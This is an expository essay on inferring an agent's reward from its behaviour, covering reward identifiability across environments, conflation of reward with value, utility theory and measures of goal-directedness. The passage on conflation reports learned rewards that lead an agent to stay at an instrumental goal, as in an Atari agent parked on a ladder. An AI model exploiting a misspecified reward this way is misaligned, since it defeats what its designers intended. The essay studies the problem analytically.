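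Under two assumptions about how these judgements relate to the person's wider preferences, Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward that fits the comparisons must also fit those wider preferences. The locked room shows why comparisons can help. Suppose the agent takes the key in one clip, and in another it already has the key and waits. Both clips end in Holding, so whatever follows is worth the same and cancels out. On reading A, the agent should clearly prefer the first clip (−0.22 against −1.61), but on reading B it should slightly prefer the second (−1.46 against −1.61). The agent never faces this choice in the room, because no state offers both actions, so someone would have to ask for the comparison.

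Comparing clips also helps with the problem that value depends on what a person *believes* will happen. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. They wrongly think that the robot can leave the left edge of a grid and reappear on the right, so they approve of moves to the left. If a program used the correct rules for the grid and assumed that the person knew them, it would conclude that the person wanted the robot to be on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's method treats the person's estimate of value as a separate unknown, which needn't be correct. The theorem about watching an agent act assumes instead that the agent knows the dynamics and plans without mistakes.

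### The cost of rewarding a means

Confusing readings A and B does no harm as long as the room stays the same, because both lead to the same policy. The locked door example does not show that mistaking means for ends is always fairly harmless, even though a machine that valued everything a person valued, whether as an end or as a means, would seem likely to behave much as the person would want.

Marklund and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and the vegetables, also constructed a small environment in which misreading a human's choices has serious consequences. It has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, moving leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise nothing happens. From the instrumental goal, moving leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The reward is 0 in the common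 state, −1 at the instrumental goal and M at the terminal goal, where M is large. The human wants the highest average reward per step, without discounting, and the agent always follows the best policy for the reward it has.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the agent's reward is slightly wrong and gives 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. The value column shows how much better it is to start from each state than from the common state, under the true reward and the best policy.

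| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

Under the mistaken reward, always moving earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get, even though the mistaken reward is still twenty times as high for the terminal goal as for the instrumental one. Any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal would have had the same effect.

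This mistake differs from reward shaping, which rewards the agent for a change in potential, so an agent that stays where it is doesn't keep collecting the reward. Here the agent gets the reward again at every step it stays at the instrumental goal, even though the human wanted it only to pass through.

Marklund and colleagues define the error as conflation. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates reward with value if it is a mixture of the two:

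c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*.

Here r is the true reward, V* is the value under the best policy, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. The constants c > 0 and k allow for changes of scale that don't affect behaviour. The mistaken reward in the table is very close to a mixture with β = 0.1. With these numbers, a β just over 0.06 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

Their first theorem generalises this to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. The agent will end up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem applies only to this three-state environment, but they expect similar trouble in other environments that have both rewarding states the agent can't visit often and low-reward states that are easy to stay in and useful for reaching the rewarding ones.

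The second theorem shows how a program could acquire such a reward. In a common method of training AI systems, people compare pairs of clips, and a program infers a reward that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. If they also take into account where the clip ends, as Marklund and Van Roy suggest, the program will conflate value with reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. More data wouldn't correct the error, because the program's model of how people choose is wrong.

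Marklund and colleagues prove in their third theorem that an agent trained on that learned reward always does as badly as possible in the three-state environment if M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. Longer clips would give some information about reward as well as value, but they expect the learned reward to remain a mixture of the two.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their best evidence comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward favoured states from which success looked likely, and the program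 climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

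## What several environments add, and what they assume

Readings A and B predict the same behaviour only while taking the key leads to Holding. Suppose the observer attaches the key to a strong spring that pulls it back to its hook whenever the agent takes it, returning the agent to Start. Waiting also leaves the agent in Start, so the two actions can differ only in their immediate rewards. Under reading A, taking the key gives 1.39 more reward than waiting, so the agent still takes it with probability 0.8. Under reading B, both actions give the same reward, so the probability falls to 0.5.

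In the original room, the agent's choice in Start depends on reward and value together:

log [π(take) / π(wait)] = f(Start, take) − f(Start, wait) + 0.9 × [V(Holding) − V(Start)].

In the spring room the value term drops out:

log [π′(take) / π′(wait)] = f(Start, take) − f(Start, wait).

The observer can see both left-hand sides, and subtracting one from the other gives the value term. If the agent takes the key half the time in the spring room, the whole 1.39 came from what the key led to. If it takes the key 65% of the time, taking the key is partly an end, in itself worth 0.62 more than waiting, and partly a means, which adds another 0.77.

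The spring room doesn't show whether the agent values going through the door for itself or for what lies beyond it. Once the agent has a key, the door leads to the same things in both rooms, so the agent goes through with probability 0.8 in each. To separate the two motives, the observer needs a room where neither action leads anywhere, such as one that keeps the spring but has the doorway bricked up. In this sealed room, the observer sometimes starts the agent with a key to see whether it still tries the door. The same subtraction then gives V(Outside) − V(Holding). With both differences known, the formula from Theorem 1 gives every reward, up to one constant added to all of them.

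Four sets of rewards that fit the original room perfectly now make different predictions:

| Rewards | Takes the key on a spring | Tries the bricked-up door |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A: no state is better to be in than another | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reading B: taking the key earns no more than waiting | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Waiting earns 0 in every state | 0.8 | over 0.9999 |
| Rewards depend only on the state | 0.5 | 0.5 |

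The last two rows contain the common assumptions that gave different answers about the key when the observer had only one room. With the sealed room added, they become predictions that the observer can check.

The only reward the equations assign to the key itself is for *taking* it. An agent that likes *having* a key would also lose interest in one that springs back, because taking it would be a means of having it. Such an agent would have a higher reward for the actions in Holding.

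### How different two environments must be

Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Take two environments with the same states and actions, and mark everything that belongs to the second with a tilde. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for every state s and action a,

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ gives every state the same number. Each side of the equation is a shaping reward for its own environment, so the condition means that the only change with no effect in either environment is adding a constant.

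Their Theorem 2 concerns two agents with the same reward, each following the best policy for its own environment. If the environments are value-distinguishing, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. To prove it, they write the formula for the reward twice, once for each environment, and set the two versions equal:

λ log [π(a|s) / π̃(a|s)] = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + ṽ(s).

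The policies and dynamics are known, so these are linear equations in the unknown values v and ṽ. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the equation in the definition, and therefore only by constants, so the reward is also determined up to a constant. With three states and two actions, there are six equations for six unknown values. If the observer pairs the original room with the spring room, V(Outside) can still take any value, whereas pairing the original room with the sealed room leaves only the constant undetermined.

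The two environments can have the same dynamics if their discount factors differ enough in effect. In the locked room, changing the discount factor alone would be enough to determine the reward. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.5, then under reading A the agent would still take the key 80% of the time, since it gains nothing by looking ahead. If rewards depend only on the state, the predicted figure would fall to 59%. An experimenter could imitate this change by giving each session a fixed chance of ending after every step, which makes later rewards count for less.

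A deadline can also help identify the reward within a single environment. The last choice before a session ends depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the ending, because no later action can follow. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues (2021) to show when a policy that changes as the deadline approaches is enough to determine the reward. The observer must know the value of the ending, and the reward must not change over time. For the locked room, sessions of three steps would be enough.

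### An observer who designs the rooms

Two well-chosen environments are enough in this model because the agent's choices are partly random. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, so the observer needs more environments. Amin and Singh (2016) study this type of agent in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, and they let the observer choose each environment after seeing the results of the last.

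Amin and Singh separate two reasons why an observer can't pin down a reward. In the first, which they call representational unidentifiability and regard as superficial, the rewards differ only in their units. For example, four states could be given rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the second, experimental unidentifiability, the rewards really differ, but the experiments so far haven't separated them. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y enough to pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show that y matters too, and how much. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

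If the observer can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision required on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or swap to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble that sends it permanently to either the worst state or the best. The observer repeatedly halves the range of possible odds until the agent is close to indifferent. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments.

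An exact maximiser with the state-based rewards that fit the locked room should be indifferent between staying in Holding and a gamble with about a 13% chance of Outside and an 87% chance of Start. The observer could offer that gamble only with a device that moves the agent anywhere with any chosen probability, and Amin and Singh accept that such power is unrealistic. For an observer with a limited set of environments, they propose always choosing the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this does almost as well as the best possible plan with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the same problem for agents whose choices are partly random, and claims the first guarantees on how many demonstrations an observer needs when choosing between a fixed set of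 dynamics.

### Several experts, and features nobody controls

It is hard to tell by looking at two environments whether they are value-distinguishing. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent test that a computer can run. They put the equations for the unknown values into a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of equations left once redundant ones are removed. With n states, two environments settle the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The locked room has three states, so the rank must be 5. The original and spring rooms give 4, and the original and sealed rooms give 5.

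The environments don't have to differ greatly, at least in simulation. Rolland and colleagues simulated two experts on a grid of 100 squares. One expert's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. The two experts' policies were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

They also prove that if the environment has an exogenous variable, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a single constant. An exogenous variable is a feature that the agent can't influence and that changes only according to its own past, such as the weather. Suppose every action earns an extra 5 on windy days. The agent gets the 5 whatever it does, so the bonus never affects its choices. The observer can therefore add a different constant to the reward for each kind of weather without changing any prediction.

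An observer can often predict behaviour without knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards recovered from two environments always give the right policy in a third if, and only if, watching an expert in the third would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid with wind, watching more than four experts would not have ruled out any more either. The recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new distribution of winds.

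Similarly, in the locked room example, suppose the observer has watched the original room and the spring room but still can't choose between reading B and a reading in which rewards depend only on the state. The two readings differ on whether going through the door is rewarding in itself. But if the spring works only half the time, the agent takes the key with probability 0.77 under either reading, so the observer can predict its behaviour in that room without knowing which of its goals are ends.

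Restricting the possible rewards is another way to make up for missing information. In an economic model of a company deciding how much to invest, productivity is exogenous, and the matrix had rank 552 when it needed 799. Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and investment. The same two environments then identified the weights exactly.

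### Can a fixed reward be wrong?

Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh, and Rolland and colleagues all assume that the reward is fixed across environments, though the dynamics and sometimes the discount factor can change. Someone who thinks that the agent has context-dependent goals denies that the reward is fixed, so the theorems can't settle the dispute by themselves.

If every environment can have its own reward, Theorem 1 applies to each one separately, and the observer can choose a new set of values for each. So any set of policies fits some context-dependent reward, provided that every action always has some chance of being chosen. Adding environments doesn't help, because each one adds as many unknown values as it has states.

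A single fixed reward can fail to explain behaviour across several environments. In the spring room, an agent that starts with a key in its hand faces the same door and the same possible futures as in the original room. With a fixed reward, it must therefore go through the door with the same probability in both rooms. If the observer instead finds a probability of 0.8 in the original room and 0.5 in the spring room, the equations require log 4 to equal log 1, so no fixed reward fits. A context-dependent reward can fit, for example one that makes the door and waiting equally rewarding whenever there is a spring on the key.

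In each of the three rooms (original, spring and sealed), the agent makes a two-way choice in three states, so the observer measures nine independent probabilities. A fixed reward has six numbers, one of which is only the constant, so it has five adjustable numbers to fit nine measurements, and most sets of measurements would refute it. A reward that can differ between rooms without restriction has eighteen numbers and can fit any nine measurements, so its fit is not evidence for it. If a fixed reward fits all three rooms, that is evidence in its favour, because it could have failed.

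Cao and colleagues describe a parallel case in which the reward depends on time instead of context. If the reward can change at every step before a deadline, every policy fits some reward, and the observer can again choose the values freely. If the reward must stay the same throughout, none may fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same result about changing rewards and narrows the possible rewards with assumptions about sparsity and rank. Similar assumptions could limit goals that depend on context. For example, an observer could disprove the claim that an agent has one reward when the door is locked and another when it is open, as long as they can watch the agent in several environments with locked doors and several with open ones.

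A failed fit doesn't prove that the agent's ends changed, because the equations also assume that the agent knows the dynamics, plans perfectly and chooses with the same degree of randomness in every room. An agent that was tired or confused in the spring room might go through the door less often without wanting anything different.

Whether behaviour can rule out a fixed reward also depends on the model of choice. Amin and Singh study an exact maximiser. A constant reward fits anything such an agent does, however many environments the observer tries, so they set constant rewards aside. For the partly random agent, a constant reward implies even odds at every choice, so an 80% preference for the key rules it out.

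### Recovering a reward within each context

An observer who suspects that goals depend on context can keep the context fixed while changing the dynamics. Suppose a lamp in the room is sometimes red and sometimes green, and its colour does not affect the outcome of any action. The observer watches the agent in the original room and the sealed room under the red lamp, then in both rooms under the green lamp. Each colour gives a value-distinguishing pair, so the observer can recover a reward for each colour and compare the two.

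| | Original room: takes key, uses door | Sealed room: takes key, tries door |
|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Green lamp | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |

In these invented results, the reward under the red lamp depends only on the state, and being outside is worth by far the most. Under the green lamp, the agent has the rewards of reading A and takes the key for its own sake. Its ends change with the colour of the lamp, although it behaves the same way in the original room under both.

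This method still assumes a constant reward, but only within each colour. The observer can test that assumption by adding more rooms. If the spring room under the red lamp doesn't fit the reward recovered from the other two, the agent's goals depend on something besides the lamp, or the model of its choices is wrong.

Rolland and colleagues' negative result limits the comparison. As long as the agent can't control the lamp, its colour is an exogenous variable, and the observer can't tell whether the agent prefers red evenings to green ones. That preference doesn't affect how the agent behaves under either colour. It would matter if the agent had a switch for the lamp, because its goals under one colour might then give it a reason to avoid the other. To learn the preference, the observer would have to watch how the agent used the switch.

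The observer's inference can still fail, because the agent may treat the change in dynamics as a change of context. Unlike the original room, the sealed room has a spring on the key and a wall behind the door. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time there, under a red lamp. This could be because the key is only a means, as the observer concludes, or because the agent values taking keys for its own sake only in rooms without springs. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in each room, whatever the colour of the lamp.

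Hiding the spring from the agent wouldn't solve this. If the agent doesn't know that the key will spring back, it will keep taking the key as a means to the door, and the test won't work. If it does know, its goals could depend on the spring. The observer can only make this explanation less plausible, by making the key useless in many unrelated ways and checking that one reward fits them all, since a defender of context-dependent goals would have to redefine the context for each new way.

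### Small differences and mistaken beliefs

Even with a fixed reward, two environments can be different enough for the theorem but too similar to be useful. Suppose the spring works only 10% of the time. Reading A predicts that the agent takes the key with probability 0.8, while rewards that depend only on the state predict 0.797. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the observer would need well over 100,000 choices to tell the two predictions apart. If the spring always works, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.5, and fewer than 20 choices are enough.

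Equations like those for the weak spring are ill-conditioned, meaning that a small error in the measurements causes a large error in the solution. Cao and colleagues warn that any real estimate of a policy or of the dynamics contains error, so practical work often needs a well-conditioned pair of environments. Tiny errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the rank test wrongly classify two environments as value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues therefore add a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors.

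The agent may also be wrong about the dynamics. If it hasn't noticed the spring, it will keep taking the key 80% of the time in order to reach the door. An observer who assumes that the agent knows about the spring will then conclude that it takes the key for its own sake. Letting the agent practise in the new room would help, but the observer would then be relying on practice to correct the agent's beliefs.

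Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, isolate the effect of unknown beliefs. In their main setting, the observer can measure the agent's utility directly and knows that the agent maximises it. The agent's beliefs about what each decision leads to are also correct in the environment where the observer has watched it, a condition they call grounding. But the observer doesn't know what mechanisms the agent thinks produce those outcomes, and so doesn't know what the agent would expect after a change.

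Their example is a medical AI choosing between two treatments, where a good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one 0. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure. The second treatment worked for all of them and the first for half. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what would have happened at that blood pressure, and the AI might believe anything about it. It could therefore expect the second treatment to succeed in 40% to 100% of the new patients, and the first in 20% to 80%.

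The AI's expected advantage from choosing the second treatment must then lie between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This rules out the belief that the second treatment is worse by more than 0.4, but the AI could still choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete models of the disease that agree on all the original data. An AI with one model would expect success rates of 80% for the second treatment and 20% for the first, while an AI with the other would expect 40% for the second and 80% for the first. The two AIs would choose opposite treatments despite having the same goal and the same record of behaviour.

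Their first theorem gives the condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. When nothing else is known about the patient, the highest utility the AI could expect from that option must be below the lowest it could expect from the other. If 90% of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would have been 90% to 100% for the second treatment and 45% to 55% for the first, so the observer could have been sure that the AI would not choose the first. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed without learning what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

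These limits apply even though the observer knows what the AI wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health, which the observer can't measure. If a good measured outcome is also good by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time, the lower bound on the second treatment's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the measured outcome relates to the AI's standard, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

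## Whether context-dependent goals fit a utility function

An agent that wants keys for their own sake only under a green lamp has ends that depend on its surroundings. Whether it can be described as an expected-utility maximiser depends on what counts as an outcome. The main argument for describing agents this way rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, and the theorem leaves this open.

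### What the theorem assumes and delivers

The theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a known probability. The agent's preferences between lotteries have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
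- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is.

For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its scale, and its values represent the agent's preferences between gambles. In the umbrella example, staying dry with an umbrella had a utility halfway between getting wet and staying dry with free hands, so the walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing a fair coin for the other two outcomes.

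### Preferences that reverse

Suppose an agent can have either a key or a coin. Under a red lamp it takes the key, and under a green lamp it takes the coin. No utility function over the two items fits, because the key would need a higher utility than the coin and also a lower one. If the outcome includes the colour of the lamp, the contradiction disappears:

U(red, key) = 1, U(red, coin) = 0, U(green, key) = 0, U(green, coin) = 1.

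So a goal that depends on context can meet all four conditions, but with the larger outcomes, completeness also requires the agent to have a preference between a key under a red lamp and a coin under a green one. The agent never faces that choice unless it can control the lamp.

Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that people have preferences this complete. Kim describes an experiment in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and a job paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later they were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the $31,500 job, and most named more than $36,500, which implies a preference for the $31,500 job. The only change in context was the form of the question. Kim argues that requiring preferences to be consistent across all decisions would require people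 to rank every possible state of the world in complete detail, which nobody can do. On Kim's view, preferences have to be consistent only within a single decision.

The lamp agent's choices also fit two different sets of preferences. A "steady" agent wants keys on red evenings and coins on green evenings, whatever colour the lamp is now. A "shifting" agent wants keys on every evening while the lamp is red, and coins on every evening while it is green. The two behave identically as long as each choice affects only the present evening. An observer could tell them apart by offering a choice, under the red lamp, between a key voucher and a coin voucher for a green evening. The steady agent would pick the coin voucher, while the shifting agent would pick the key voucher and then pay to exchange it once the lamp turned green. This makes the shifting agent vulnerable to a money pump, a series of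 trades that leaves it poorer.

The utility function above describes the steady agent, but no function over pairs of lamp and item describes the shifting agent, because that agent changes its mind about which item it should have on a green evening.

### A utility function for any behaviour

An observer can rescue even the shifting agent by making the outcomes larger still. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) takes this to its limit. Let an outcome be a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does, and define

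U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step and would collect less under any other policy, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for an agent that takes keys in order to get out, one that values them for their own sake, and one that takes them because it follows a rule.

It also works for a robot that only twitches. The robot isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, and it wouldn't protect its ability to twitch. Shah finds it hard to attribute any preferences to the robot, yet it is a perfect expected-utility maximiser for the function that assigns 1 to each of its twitches.

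This doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's conditions concern probabilities. If the world is deterministic and the observer sees only what the agent does, the conditions require only a transitive ranking of histories. The observer can always construct one by ranking the history that happened above all the others.

Shah concludes that a utility function's fit to an agent's behaviour does not alone show that the agent has goals. He is responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI system would look like an expected-utility maximiser, so it would pursue goals and be dangerous if they were slightly wrong. He thinks this argument needs a further premise about goals, and that people might be able to build intelligent systems without goals. However, he expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a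 function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

### Limiting what counts as an outcome

Shah notes that the theorem is more informative if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. Suppose the robot's arm swings left and right for ever. If the robot preferred the arm on the left, it would move it there and stop. The swinging therefore fits a utility function over snapshots only if both positions have the same utility, in which case anything the robot did would fit. An observer who rules out complete indifference can reject the claim that the robot is maximising such a function. But snapshots exclude too much, because someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what they said last week, which a snapshot of today may not record.

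Another approach is to count context as part of an outcome only when there is a good reason to. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when there is a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when the large one is gone. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices. The guest's behaviour makes sense if being seen to take the largest slice is part of the outcome.

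The philosopher John Broome has proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. By this rule the guest is consistent, because someone who doesn't want to look greedy has a reason to care whether a slice is the largest on the plate. The lamp agent would probably be inconsistent, because the colour of a lamp doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer coins to keys. But to apply the rule, an observer needs a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and can't get one from the agent's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues accept Sen's similar claim that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices.

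### Stronger desires and stronger beliefs

Context can also make a goal more or less important without reversing any preference. Such changes are harder to detect, because an agent that cares more about a goal when it rains can behave exactly like one that thinks rain is more likely.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the probabilities are known. In 1954 Leonard Savage set out to derive an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its choices between bets. Suppose a bet pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry. Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, when she needs taxis. Beth thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, and money is worth the same to her in both. The bet's expected utility is

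for Ann: ½ × 2x + ½ × y = x + ½y

for Beth: ⅔ × x + ⅓ × y = ⅔ × (x + ½y).

Beth's figure is always two thirds of Ann's, so they rank all bets on rain in the same order. For example, each would pay up to 67p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. Someone who saw only their bets could not tell whether Beth expects more rain than Ann or Ann cares more about money when it rains.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the general rule. An observer can replace an agent's probabilities with any others, as long as none is 0, and then multiply the utilities in each state of the world by that state's old probability divided by its new one. If the observer attributes Beth's probabilities to Ann, a pound becomes worth 2 × (½ ÷ ⅔) = 1.5 to Ann in the rain and 1 × (½ ÷ ⅓) = 1.5 in dry weather, so she looks just like Beth.

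Savage avoided the problem by assuming state-independence, that a consequence has the same utility in every state of the world. In letters to the mathematician Robert Aumann, he admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The assumption can badly mislead an observer. In Tsakas's version of an example from those letters, a man is paralysed and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. An observer who assumed state-independence would conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. She would pay so little because an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can spend it together.

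*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) warns against confusing state-independent utilities with state-independent *preferences*. Savage's axioms require only that the agent ranks consequences in the same order in every state. Choices can violate this requirement, as the lamp agent's do. Ann's choices satisfy it, because she prefers more money to less in any weather, even though her utilities depend on the weather. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the further assumption that utilities are state-independent "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

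Some theorists have replied that this doesn't matter because all the versions predict the same bets. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for purposes other than predicting bets. For instance, the husband's employer might want to use the wife's opinion when deciding whether to extend his contract. An observer who wants to know an agent's ends is in the same position as the employer.

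Separating the two requires other kinds of choices. In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze suggested studying agents that can influence which state occurs. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the agent's preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities and require its actual preferences to be consistent with them. If Ann and Beth both supposed that the chance of rain was one half, Ann would still pay 67p for the ticket, but Beth would pay only 50p. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize, much like the pairs of lamp and item.

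Tsakas proposes a method that needs only ordinary bets, but not on whether the husband recovers. Suppose he joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he got, so her bets on whether it was the placebo reveal how likely she thinks that is. If she thinks the chance that he got the placebo is 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't, the laws of probability imply that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo and 40% on the drug. The 10% is her original belief about his recovery. Once we know this belief, her insurance choice shows how much more she values money if he recovers.

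### How many preference orderings explain any behaviour?

An observer who sees only an agent's choices can still ask how much context-dependence is needed to explain them. Kalai and colleagues imagine an agent that picks one option from every menu that can be made from N options. They look for the smallest set of preference orderings in which every pick ranks highest on its menu under at least one ordering. One ordering is enough if the agent's preferences are consistent, and an explanation explains less as it uses more orderings.

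N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any behaviour over N options. The proof starts with an option b that the agent does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets an ordering that puts it first and b second. When the agent picks one of those options, the ordering that puts it first explains the choice. When the agent picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some other option is missing, and b is the best available option in the ordering that puts the missing one first.

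With 20 options there are over a million menus, yet 19 orderings can explain any set of picks. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero. With many options, an agent that picked at random would therefore almost certainly need the maximum, so if two orderings are enough to explain an agent's picks, that is evidence that it isn't picking at random.

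However, a person's choices can need more orderings than the person has ends. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also includes frog's legs. These choices need two orderings, but on Sen's explanation the customer wants only a good meal in both cases and takes the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. With N slices on the plate, the tea party guest's choices need log₂N orderings, rounded up, or 4 for 16 slices, even though the guest's only motives are liking cake and not wanting to look greedy.

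The opposite error is also possible. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who does the most moral thing available unless it would cost too much, and otherwise does whatever is best for themselves. This person might give £50 to charity when the only alternative is to give nothing, but give nothing when £5,000 is also an option. Describing these choices takes two orderings. Another person might instead do the most moral thing if it is moral enough, and otherwise whatever is best for themselves. This description also has two motives and a switch between them, but a single ordering fits it. That ordering ranks the sufficiently moral options by how moral they are, and puts all the others below them in order of self-interest.

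### Using prediction to choose

A utility function fitted to each twitch after it happens doesn't predict the next one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, uses this to distinguish the twitching robot from agents with goals. A one-line program that keeps printing "twitch" predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the world and works out which action maximises the robot's utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, the best way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to assume that it wants to win. The reply proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected-utility maximiser.

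Shah answered that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but this gives them no reason to fear it. His objection applies more to the version in which "best" means most convenient for a particular observer than to the version about the shortest program.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how much attributing goals to a system helps to predict what it does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals is justified when it helps with prediction. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesised utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

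A mouse with this goal might be more or less competent, so the hypothesis has to cover every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. In this example, these policies make the probability of an action proportional to exp(βU), where a larger β means greater competence. The best match is β = log 2, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average gain in log-probability over guessing at random:

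0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative.

The measure makes it possible to see what context adds. Suppose a key lies on one side of the lamp agent and a coin on the other, and they swap places at random. The lamp is equally often red and green. An observer can let the utility function depend on more or fewer features of the situation and calculate the best score for each agent:

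| What utility may depend on | Always gets the key | Gets the key when red, the coin when green | Always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
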